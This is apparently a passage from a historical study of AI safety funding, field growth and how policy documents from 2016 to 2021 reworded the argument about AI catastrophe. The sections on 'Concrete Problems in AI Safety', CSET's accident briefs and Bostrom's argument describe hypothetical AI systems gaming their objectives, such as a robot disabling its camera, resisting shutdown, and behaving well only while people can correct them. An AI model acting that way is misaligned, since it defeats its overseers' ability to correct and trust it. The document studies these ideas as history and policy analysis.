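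MIRI (2020) announced a 2020 grant of $7,703,750, its largest ever. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records $6,243,750 of that total, so adding the two figures would count $6.24 million twice. The other $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had begun to give through Open Philanthropy. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, MIRI expected to receive $4.38 million a year, or about 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021, which implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year. Its 2016 budget was $1.75 million, as much as the whole field had spent in 2014.

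The largest grants went to Georgetown, for the think tank that later counted news frames in *Contending Frames*. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and may encourage an arms race, and good advice could make them more careful. The foundation also had great confidence in the centre's first director, Jason Matheny, the former head of the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, and said it would reconsider its support if he left. It acknowledged that the grant might be too early to produce useful advice, or might lead to the premature regulation that Karnofsky feared.

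Open Philanthropy also funded people entering the field. It lists $6.87 million for the doctoral fellows it chose between 2018 and 2021, and $1.84 million for the class of 2022. Its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a grant of $2.4 million over four years to Yoshua Bengio's institute. These grants were much smaller than Georgetown's, but they brought the subject into ordinary computer science departments.

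Fear of catastrophe motivated Open Philanthropy's AI awards, which came to about $229 million from 2015 to 2021. But more than half of the money went to a security think tank at Georgetown, which received $102 million (44%), and to OpenAI, which was building advanced AI and received 13%. Russell's centre and MIRI, the recipients closest to the argument about loss of control, received about 14% between them.

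### How one grant changes the trend

Donation records usually count a whole grant in the year it was awarded, although the recipient spends it over several years. The next table shows Open Philanthropy's AI awards in millions of dollars. The second column counts each grant in full in its award year. The third spreads the $55 million grant to Georgetown evenly over 2019 to 2023, at $11 million a year. The last column also spreads the next two largest grants, to OpenAI in 2017 and to Georgetown in August 2021, over three years each.

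| Year | All grants in the year of award | 2019 Georgetown grant spread | Three largest grants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2016 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2017 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 23.2 |
| 2018 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 14.3 |
| 2019 | 63.8 | 19.8 | 29.8 |
| 2020 | 19.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| 2021 | 90.8 | 101.8 | 75.8 |

Giving fell by 69% between 2019 and 2020 on the usual method, but rose by 55% if the Georgetown grant is spread over several years. The entire difference comes from assigning $44 million of that grant to different years.

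The 2018 figures are an even more misleading guide to how much work was going on, because they count only new commitments. Open Philanthropy's awards fell by 90%, from $43.2 million to $4.3 million. The retreat account predicts such a drop, and *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* had warned of a possible "funding cliff" that year, when the Future of Life Institute's first grants would end. But OpenAI was still receiving $10 million a year under its 2017 grant, and Russell's centre and MIRI were also in the middle of multi-year grants.

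Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021, counting each grant in the year it was awarded. The total rose by about $9 million a year after inflation, but the line explained only 42% of the variation between years, and with seven data points a slope that steep could arise by chance about one time in nine. Much of the unevenness comes from counting the whole of each grant in its award year. A line through the second column above explains half of the variation, and a line through the last column explains three quarters, so the growth was steadier than the award dates suggest. But spreading the money evenly is itself a guess, because a new think tank takes time to hire people and probably spends less in its first year than in its third.

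Grilo also found no clear trend in the size of individual grants. The foundation was giving more in total, but it made many modest grants and a few huge ones, so each year's total depended heavily on whether a huge one fell in that year.

### The missing governance money

A dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, compiled in 2026, puts funding for work on AI governance at $0.4 million in 2018, $1.5 million in 2020 and $3.6 million in 2021. The total then nearly tripled to $10.3 million the next year, and by 2023 it was $18.4 million. By these figures, governance funding grew 46-fold in five years. The dataset's compiler concluded that the subject "exploded after ChatGPT".

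The dataset's yearly totals for governance can't include the grants to Georgetown, because the centre there received two awards in 2021 worth a combined $46.9 million, thirteen times the dataset's total for that year. Elsewhere, the same dataset describes the $55 million Georgetown grant as the largest governance grant of its time. The yearly totals probably cover only a narrow category in a list of donations, and Open Philanthropy filed the Georgetown grants under the general category of AI risk.

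With the Georgetown money included and the two multi-year grants spread as before, the totals are about $12 million for 2020, $36 million for 2021, $34 million for 2022 and $42 million for 2023. The steep rise then comes between 2018 and 2021, when the subject received little general news coverage, and the increase after ChatGPT is modest. Including Georgetown is debatable, since much of what it published was about competition between states, but the choice shifts the steep rise by several years and so changes its apparent cause.

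### Tallinn, small grants and cryptocurrency

The second large donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had helped found institutes concerned with existential risk well before 2016. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed about $2 million in 2019, its first year of grantmaking, $5.45 million in 2020 and $19.4 million in 2021. These totals include causes other than AI safety. In 2023, about $30 million of the $42.3 million it distributed was for AI safety.

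The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and supported people whom large foundations rarely reach. Its median AI grant was $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's, and typically paid for a few months of independent study or a career change. By the end of 2023 it had granted about $20 million, around half of it for AI safety. Open Philanthropy provided around 40% of the fund's money in 2022, so adding the two funders' totals together counts that money twice.

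In 2021 a rise in cryptocurrency prices brought much larger donations. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, twice the size of the grant that MIRI had called its largest ever a year earlier. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave MIRI $4 million and the Future of Life Institute tokens valued at $665 million. At that valuation, the gift to the Future of Life Institute was worth nearly three times everything Open Philanthropy had awarded for AI since 2015.

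Most tallies of safety funding rightly leave out Buterin's $665 million for this period, because the institute could have spent only a small fraction of it by the end of 2021. Including it would make that year look like a turning point for AI safety, when the size of the gift mainly reflected a rise in cryptocurrency prices. But the gift meant that the institute, which had organised the 2015 open letter, no longer had to depend on Open Philanthropy or Musk.

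Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million, more than Open Philanthropy awarded for AI that year. Dario Amodei, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016, had left OpenAI to found the company with several colleagues, including Olah. Tallinn led the round and Moskovitz took part. The backers were investing, so they received shares and could make a profit. The company used the money both to build large models and to study their safety. Anyone including the round in a spending series would have to decide how much of such a company's work is safety research.

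These records fit the in-house account better than the migration account. The two steadiest donors, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, were already involved by 2015. The newer money from cryptocurrency went largely to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, both founded before 2016, and Delo gave his through an existing funder. There is no sign that any large foundation from outside the field took up the cause on its own before 2022.

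### Researchers and papers

According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, MIRI had the largest technical team at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just started, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. Together, the four groups had fewer than fifteen people. The company figures were guesses based on conversations within the field.

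By 2022, about 300 people were doing technical safety research and about 100 were working on governance and related subjects, according to a rough count. A 2025 update by the same person put the numbers at about 600 and 500. Growth was slow until around 2020 and then rapid. Of the 70 technical groups on the 2025 list, 5 date from before 2016 and 20 from 2016 to 2021. Nine of those 20 started in 2021, including Anthropic and Redwood Research.

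Both counts are approximate. They cover people at organisations known for AI safety, so they miss academics who do similar work under another name, as one such academic pointed out. They also include some people who work on other things. For example, the 2025 count includes 25 people at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of transformative AI.

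The growth came late, as one would expect if the early grants paid for training and institutions, since a doctoral fellow chosen in 2018 might finish in 2022 or 2023. This timing doesn't prove the grants caused the growth, because language models were improving quickly around 2020 and would have drawn some researchers to the subject anyway.

Papers are easier to count than people, though the result depends on the search terms. The compiler of the 2026 dataset searched the preprint server arXiv for phrases specific to AI safety, counting each paper once, and found 351 papers from 2021, 427 from 2022 and 3,813 from 2025. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of papers grew ninefold, while the number of technical researchers at safety organisations only doubled. Most of the extra papers therefore probably came from people outside those organisations, as the phrases spread through ordinary machine-learning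 research. The clearest example is training models on human preferences, which had become a standard way to make chatbots useful by 2025. The dataset has 25 papers on this and closely related methods from 2021, and 1,777 from 2025.

For 2021, then, the records describe a field of a few hundred people and about one paper a day.

### Next to the rest of AI

Even the highest total for safety spending is tiny compared with the money going into AI itself. OpenAI's founders announced commitments of $1 billion in 2015, about 300 times what the safety field spent that year. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 essay by Open Philanthropy leaders Berger and Oehlsen, says that capital spending on AI data centres passed $200 billion in 2024, nearly ten times the level of 2015. That implies a little over $20 billion in 2015, or more than $6,000 on data centres for every dollar spent on safety.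 The ratio is crude, because it compares equipment with salaries and because companies' own safety spending is hard to separate from product development, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

A few million dollars can double a field of a few dozen people, so donors could have an effect without matching the industry's spending. But their grants were so small by comparison that AI safety could expand many times over between 2015 and 2021 without being noticed by people who followed AI as a business.

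Berger and Oehlsen recalled that Open Philanthropy's early estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had "felt very bold at the time", but noted that by 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2033. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for $40 million of technical safety research, several times what it had awarded for AI in its first two years. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November.

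The foundation's recent totals are no easier to establish than its older ones. The grants in its database for technical safety research in 2024 add up to about $28 million, but the foundation has given a figure of about $50 million. Grilo's trend line put the foundation's total AI grants for 2025 at $105 million, but the foundation has not published a total for that year.

It is also no longer the main source of money. Governments paid for almost none of this work before 2022. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and Canada and Australia later set up their own institutes. The 2026 dataset records about $335 million in grants and public programmes between 2024 and mid-2026. Governments are the largest group of funders, though some of this money is in budgets they have announced but not yet spent. Venture capitalists have put a further $268 million into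 start-ups that sell security or safety tools for AI.

The largest recent pledge came from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that Open Philanthropy once helped to fund. In March 2026 the foundation said it would give away $1 billion within a year, after granting $7.6 million in 2024 (Almeida, 2026). The money is for several causes, including health, and the total does not show how much will go to safety.

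## Think-tank and government documents: how the argument was reworded

Governments paid for almost no AI safety research before 2022, but government committees and donor-supported think tanks had been writing about AI since 2016. The wording of these documents is as informative as their number, because officials could discuss human extinction openly, leave it out, or deal with part of the problem under a more familiar name such as accidents, reliability or security.

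### The White House in 2016

In October 2016, the Obama White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Officials had held five public workshops, one of them on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a request for information.

The Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, fairly summarised the argument for AI risk, in which machines design better machines and people end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It called this a "dystopian vision" familiar from science fiction and concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

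The Council reasoned that governments should do almost the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of privacy, security and safety, and fund some research on more distant ones. It did not say that the fears were baseless. By this reasoning, governments could act without first settling the dispute about superintelligence.

Whether this is right depends on how long the preparations take. Research on reliable software is useful whether or not the fears are justified. But a treaty to inspect AI laboratories, or a law requiring companies to show they can control a system before building it, would be worthwhile mainly if they are, and either could take many years to negotiate. The Council recommended one measure that fits poorly with its argument. It wanted the government to track milestones on the way to general AI, watch other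 countries' progress, and ask companies for warning when a milestone was near. Such warnings are most useful if the government would change its policy in response. The Council noted that competition might make companies more secretive and the tracking harder.

The report is also not entirely consistent about dates. The covering letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. A later chapter cites Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half of the researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. The Council considered such predictions highly uncertain and preferred what it called the consensus of private-sector experts. Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10%, which could also be called unlikely, but he took it as a reason to spend millions of dollars. He and the White House may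 have disagreed less about the odds than about how policy should respond to a small chance of an enormous change.

Obama expressed a view similar to the Council's in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes. He said he had told his national security staff to worry more about nearer threats, but he saw "some prudence" in having benchmarks that would show when general intelligence was approaching. MIRI called the Council's report "very promising" even though it gave MIRI's concerns little space, perhaps because MIRI was used to seeing them left out of government documents.

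### The cleaning robot

The Council's pages on safety rely heavily on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that six researchers published in June 2016. The first three, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were the three who had advised Karnofsky. The six wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and argued that researchers could discuss these more precisely without bringing in superintelligence.

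"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase to finish faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. It has to distinguish a sweet wrapper from a phone without asking about every object. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office.

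After quoting the list, the National Science and Technology Council described the problems as a whole as a matter of giving machines common sense. That description fits the wet mop example but not the camera example, where a robot that blinds itself has found the best way to satisfy the objective it was given, as in the third step of the argument for AI risk. Melanie Mitchell and Stuart Russell later disagreed over much the same point. If machines lack only common sense, they should fail less as they become more capable, but they may fail in worse ways if their objective is wrong.

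As a remedy, the Council proposed that AI become a mature engineering discipline, like those behind aircraft, bridges and power plants, whose engineers had learned to test their designs, manage risk and explain it to others. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, had asked for almost exactly this in its submission, which MIRI excerpts along with others. In it, Stephen Smith wrote that losing control of AI was "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems", and that most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's ideas about superintelligence.

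Other submissions were harsher. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI depended on machines becoming sentient, which Bostrom's argument does not require. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, told officials to avoid alarming language and leave doomsday scenarios to novelists and school debating clubs. Manuel Beltran of Boeing sent one of the few worried replies from outside the field. He thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", but was at least as concerned that the rich and powerful would make copies of their own minds.

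Rather than stressing extinction, the excerpt from the submission by Bostrom's institute gives four "shovel ready" research topics: supervising a system when feedback is rare, keeping it from learning to resist interruption, preventing it from exploiting its reward, and inferring what people want. The first and third are also among the cleaning robot's problems. The rewording therefore began with the people who had developed the argument for existential risk, who were already presenting it to the government as a list of engineering tasks.

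NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, published a companion research plan the same month, and its wording is closer to Bostrom's. One paragraph, under the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", raises the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software rewrites itself. It calls for research on how to check that such a system keeps its original goals, confine it during evaluation, teach it users' values, and make those values resistant to modification. The plan's safety chapter doesn't explain why a system's escape might be a disaster, and it mentions catastrophic risk from AGI only in the title of a paper cited in a footnote.

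### What Oxford and Cambridge wrote

The university centres changed their subject as well as their wording when they addressed a wide audience. Their best-known policy document of the period, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), had 26 authors from 14 institutions. Its lead authors were Miles Brundage of Bostrom's institute, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* in 2015, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The report looked about five years ahead, at dangers such as personalised phishing emails, drone attacks and fake videos. It explicitly excluded dangers that involve no malice, such as rivals neglecting safety as they race each other, though it called these real and urgent.

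"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers consider how others might misuse their results and sometimes hold back from publishing them. Readers could accept these recommendations without having a view on superintelligence.

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which Bostrom's institute published that August, takes the opposite approach. Dafoe, who had defended Bostrom alongside Russell in 2016, defined AI governance as the problem of devising global norms, policies and institutions so that people develop and use advanced AI well. He said openly that he was concerned with extreme risks, of which machines with the wrong goals were only one. He also discussed mass unemployment, stronger totalitarian governments, instability between nuclear powers, and a race in which the competitors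 sacrifice safety. In his version of the argument, companies and governments in a hurry could cause the catastrophe without any single machine suddenly escaping. He could state the stakes plainly because he was writing mainly for scholars who might join the field.

*Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper in the University of Cambridge's repository, puts the original claim to officials in a few lines. It concedes that AI was far from human-level general intelligence, but argues that with such high stakes "we cannot afford to proceed via trial and error". This is the fifth step of the argument, that a loss of control may leave no second attempt. It conflicts with the White House's confidence in engineering, since aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. The paper's proposals are mild by comparison: more research, regular conferences for officials, academics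 and companies, and better forecasting, for instance through prediction markets.

### "Loss of control" in Washington

American security officials encountered the phrase "loss of control" in a different sense. Richard Danzig, who had run the US Navy as its civilian secretary, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for a think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It discusses the use of AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems by competing militaries.

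Danzig started from the military's own reasoning that the United States needs better technology than its rivals to deter them from attacking. But deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". New weapons soon spread to countries that spend less on safety, and the more complex systems there are, the more ways they can interact. Keeping a human "in the loop" helps little, and less as time goes on. Danzig concluded that the pursuit of superiority makes some dangers worse, and he saw no reliable way even to estimate them.

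He expected "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". He predicted that the American security establishment would lose control of its creations "on a number of occasions", which assumes that it would usually regain control. He therefore advised the armed forces to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, design systems that recover well from failure, and agree with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and treaties. In Bostrom's argument, by contrast, the decisive loss of control happens once, and planning for the aftermath would be useless.

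Danzig's claim was still bold, since he was telling a military audience that winning the race could leave the country less safe. He also had that audience's attention, as the panel at the launch in June 2018 included, according to CNAS, a retired general and officials from the research agencies of the intelligence services and the Pentagon. Danzig had served in government long before the wave of 2014–2015, which would make him a good example for the migration account, except that he did not take up the original risk and Open Philanthropy had given the think tank a grant for his work on technological risk.

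Paul Scharre, who hosted the launch, separated the two ideas more sharply in Foreign Affairs the next year (2019). He wrote that the belief in an AI arms race could push every country into deploying unsafe systems, but he assured readers that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans.

### The Georgetown centre

Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He knew the original argument well, having published the paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in 2007. But CSET's stated mission was to give policymakers data-based analysis of what new technologies meant for security. Much of its early work was about computer chips, skilled workers and China.

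CSET turned to safety in a series of briefs in 2021. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* defines the field as a search for technical ways to make AI systems operate safely and reliably, and divides its problems into robustness, specification and assurance, following DeepMind's safety team. Arnold and Toner (2021) used the same division in *AI Accidents* to explain to policymakers how things might go wrong, with invented but plausible stories.

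| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | One of the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The system meets something unfamiliar | Driverless taxis brake for a singer's face on bus advertisements and cause thousands of collisions |
| Specification | The system pursues something slightly different from what people meant | Navigation apps send drivers down empty roads, which are empty because of a wildfire |
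| Assurance | People can't properly monitor or control the system | Ambulance dispatchers see software overloading a few hospitals but assume it knows best |

The story closest to Bostrom's paperclip machine is about a computer-chip factory. Managers tell their software to "minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line this quarter". The software destroys the factory's six lithography machines, worth over $100 million each, by overheating them. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts, so it can't have an unplanned outage. The mistake is the same as in Bostrom's example, but the damage ends with one bankrupt company because the software controls only one factory and doesn't plan beyond it.

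Arnold and Toner cover the fourth step, resistance to shutdown, in a single sentence. They write that an AI system "might even actively resist being controlled", either because of its design or because it learned to during training. The story that follows illustrates only resistance caused by design. An autopilot that had no goal of continuing to fly the plane reacts to a faulty instrument, and a stabilising feature weakens the pilots' attempts to correct it until the plane crashes. The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the brief's main text.

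Another brief in CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner, explains specification through King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp. It attributes the comparison to a "prominent computer scientist", and a footnote cites a 2014 essay by Stuart Russell. In that essay, the sentence after the comparison warns that a highly capable decision-maker connected to the internet could have an irreversible impact on humanity. The brief draws the milder conclusion that getting specifications right will matter more as people use machine learning in higher-stakes settings.

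### Translation or loss

There is a good case that this was a sound translation. The technical problems overlap a great deal, since a method for finding out why software misroutes ambulances might also help reveal what a much more capable system is planning. Officials also have agencies, budgets and laws for preventing accidents, and none for superintelligence. Arnold and Toner could ask for specific things:

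- a shared record of accidents and near misses, like the ones for aviation;
- federal money for safety research, which received almost none of the billions spent on AI;
- a national testbed where companies and agencies could try to make systems fail;
- cooperation with allies and perhaps with China, which faces the same risks.

A member of Congress could support all four while believing superintelligence is impossible. A danger can also be enormous without involving superintelligence. In another of the brief's stories, an American missile-defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for an attack and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders see the interceptors coming and order a retaliatory strike.

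The case that the rewording lost something essential is strongest for the first of the four proposals, keeping a record of accidents. Such a record helps if small failures come first and resemble the large ones. Bostrom had argued that a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to behave well while people could still correct it. If so, many years without harm would be falsely reassuring. Framing the risk as accidents also means assuming that companies will keep building more powerful systems and that the task is to make them less fragile. It gives no reason to delay a system that passes every test. An official who thinks of AI accidents as blackouts and crashes will probably give them a similar budget.

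The first reading seems right about research, and the second seems right about everything that depends on how large the danger is. The White House's claim that the policies were "almost exactly the same" is true only of policies that are sensible in any case. It is not true of treaties, limits on development or the power to stop a project, and the accident documents give little help in deciding whether those are needed.

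It is harder to say whether the think tanks left out the larger claim about extinction out of tact. Arnold and Toner's argument is complete without it, and people with no interest in extinction could have written the same brief. The vocabulary returned once the public had heard of the danger. CNAS (2024) discussed "catastrophic AI risks", though it still presented many of them to officials as versions of problems that already concerned the government, such as nuclear escalation and biological attacks.

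### Official texts from 2018 to 2021

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The committee said it had discussed superintelligent machines, but judged the real risks and opportunities to be far more mundane, though still pressing. It proposed a code of five principles, the last of which was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This principle would rule out much of what Bostrom feared, but it is a rule for designers and can work only if they decide what powers the machine has.

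The European Commission's expert group on AI included a short passage on possible longer-term concerns in its draft ethics guidelines of December 2018. The passage mentions conscious machines and AGI that improves itself without supervision, as matters for the very distant future. The members had not agreed on the section containing it, and they asked the public for comments. In the final guidelines of April 2019, the group moved the examples to a footnote, with the remark that many people consider them unrealistic. It still recommended regular reassessment, since the impact could be very large.

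Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, criticized the revision that month. He had helped to draw up "red lines" that Europe should never cross, including the use of AI that people can no longer understand or control. He wrote that industry representatives and others who wanted a more positive document insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published version uses "critical concerns" instead. This is one participant's account, but it suggests that the wording became milder partly because some members objected to any firm prohibitions, and not only because they doubted the science.

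In the United States, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence delivered its final report in March 2021. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had been at Asilomar, and Matheny was a member, so the commission evidently included people familiar with the argument for existential risk. But its report of more than 700 pages is mainly about competition with China. The commissioners warned that America was not prepared to "defend or compete in the AI era". They dealt with safety mostly as "justified confidence", meaning good evidence that a system will work as intended. They also recommended that the United States declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to say the same.

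The UK government went furthest, in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021. The strategy was mainly about skills, investment and growth, but one passage addressed the longer term. It conceded that AGI may seem like science fiction, but said that concern about systems that do not share human aims is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government promised to "take seriously the possibility of AGI" and to steer the technology in a "human-aligned direction". Elsewhere, the strategy explicitly named the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI and assigned the Office for AI to coordinate an assessment of it across departments. It also said that central government would work with the security services to treat both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.

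| Text | How it describes the danger | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Superintelligence, a "dystopian vision" | Little change to current policy; tracking of milestones |
| NITRD, October 2016 | Software that improves itself | Research on confinement and on learning human values |
| House of Lords committee, April 2018 | Superintelligence, as less pressing than mundane risks | Five ethical principles |
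| EU expert group, April 2019 | Longer-term concerns, with the examples in a footnote | Regular reassessment |
| US security commission, March 2021 | Mainly unreliable systems and rival powers | Testing; human control of nuclear weapons |
| UK government, September 2021 | Non-aligned AGI | Assessment of the risk across government |

The documents show no steady retreat from the argument. The British strategy is more explicit than the American text of five years earlier, and it came out a year before ChatGPT. The Lords select committee doesn't speak for the government, so the difference between its report and the strategy may reflect different authors as much as a change of mind. The strategy also discusses AGI only briefly. The government put existing systems first and added that AI could transform the world long before any system "wakes up". That phrase brings back the idea that the danger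 depends on consciousness, an idea Bostrom and Russell both rejected.

In the national government's statement that the concern was respectable, the phrase about the fringes of the field links to Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni, published in *MIT Technology Review* five years earlier. Both men were already in the field, so the citation fits the in-house account of where the argument came from. But the link doesn't establish who wrote the passage or who persuaded them, and the government accepted the conclusion as its own, which the White House had declined to do.

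### Near-term and long-term

Scholars were arguing over which dangers of AI deserved attention while officials were deciding which ones to mention. In June 2016 Kate Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* that worrying about an existential threat was a distraction from the harm AI was already doing to women, minorities and the poor. Many longtermists thought these problems were real but less important. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, described two factions, "presentists" and "futurists", and suggested that they could cooperate on shared goals, such as getting AI developers to care about the effects of their work.

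Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran two research centres in Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that dividing the concerns this way was misleading because decisions made now affect what is possible later. Transparency rules, cooperation between companies, and institutions that can inspect an algorithm would all be useful if far more capable systems arrived. A country that couldn't hold the makers of a sentencing program to account would probably be unable to hold the makers of an AGI to account either.

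The White House had used much the same reasoning to set superintelligence aside, whereas Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh used it to keep considering both subjects. The overlap alone therefore does not determine how much attention the distant danger should get.

In a 2020 paper, Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge argued that "near-term" and "long-term" each conflate four separate questions: whether the systems at issue exist already or would be much more advanced, whether their effects are immediate or lasting, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are. People can answer these in any combination. For example, someone may study today's recommendation software because it could damage democracy for generations.

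Documents that sound equally cautious can leave out different parts of the argument. In Washington, the advanced machine with goals of its own disappeared, but catastrophe remained. The missile story in *AI Accidents* is about technology that nearly exists, and its effects are as extreme as those of many imagined superintelligences. The British strategy kept the advanced machine and was vague about how bad the result might be.

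Clearer terms do not remove the disagreement. A funder with one post to fill still has to choose between a specialist in biased sentencing and a specialist in the control problem, and the choice depends on how likely AGI is and how much weight distant losses deserve. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas accepted this and proposed that the two groups agree on particular policies while still disagreeing about the reasons, as judges sometimes do. Most of these proposals came from people at or near centres that worked on long-term risk. They had more to gain from ending the dispute than critics such as Crawford, whose subject was already in the news.

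*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and counts all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety work, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. It argues that people should judge each effort on its merits, without "drawing arbitrary distinctions". That would end the quarrel over which work counts as safety, but it would also make the term less useful to an official who wants to know which danger an adviser means. The phrase "loss of control" now has a similar problem. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), it appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, yet policymakers still have no shared understanding of what it means.

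## The same people and donors, and the test of events after 2022

Books, articles, grants and policy papers are separate signs of concern only if the people behind them became concerned separately, and many did not. Open Philanthropy paid for Stuart Russell's centre while he was writing *Human Compatible* and funded the Oxford institute where Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*. It also helped pay for the 2016 survey of AI researchers and provided the founding money for the Georgetown centre that published *AI Accidents*. Because all four works came from one foundation's grantees, they are not four separate signs that concern was spreading.

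Open Philanthropy mostly funded people who were already concerned about AI, so having the same donor does not necessarily explain why they agreed. Russell was warning about AI two years before his centre opened, and Bostrom's institute was ten years old when the foundation made its first AI grant. This does not weaken their arguments, but their books are poor evidence that the concern had spread. Better evidence comes from people without these ties, such as the BBC's editors and the hundreds of researchers who answered the surveys.

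### Foundation, centre, company, government

Several of the people who appear in the grant records and policy papers also moved between these institutions.

| Person | 2016–2021 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founded the Georgetown centre (CSET), then worked in the White House | Head of the think tank RAND; trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Dario Amodei | Advised Holden Karnofsky; worked at OpenAI; co-founded Anthropic | Chief executive of Anthropic |
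| Holden Karnofsky | Ran Open Philanthropy; sat on OpenAI's board | Joined Anthropic in 2025 |
| Helen Toner | Worked at Open Philanthropy, then CSET; joined OpenAI's board | Voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 |
| Jade Leung | Helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI | Britain's AI safety body, after a post at OpenAI |

Some ties were personal. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). Altman led a $50 million investment in Dustin Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, the year before Moskovitz's foundation made its large grant to OpenAI. There is no evidence that either was made in return for the other, but each is relevant to judging the other.

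In a field this small, many such links would arise without planning, because anyone hiring for experience had to hire from the same circle. The links are therefore weak evidence of coordination, but they are good evidence that a grant, a congressional hearing and a company's safety policy could all have originated in the same few conversations.

### A study that started from the grants

The most direct research on this circle is Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and a way of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

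Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, argues on the forums and chooses a career based on those arguments. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading the forums' safety papers after work. The same community has supplied the student's friends, career plan and research literature. Ahmed and colleagues think the community sustains itself this way, and that it gains lasting influence on debates about AI as its members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

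Shazeda Ahmed explained on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that her team started from the list of projects that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund supported in 2022. The team also interviewed people in the field, most of whom Ahmed found very earnest. Not all were effective altruists or longtermists, and some hardly belonged to that community. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that computer science professors had used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and saw it as just another grant.

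The professors' case shows that everyone on a donor's list can't be assumed to be a believer. Researchers who start with one donor's grants will also mostly meet people with ties to donors, and are unlikely to find someone who reached the same view alone. Since the work began in 2022, it describes the community at its richest, after the quiet years had ended.

The study also does not establish whether the community is right. A close group can spread true and false beliefs equally efficiently, though it will be slower to notice a mistake. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses this problem, citing Ahmed's team on the group's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so outsiders can check them.

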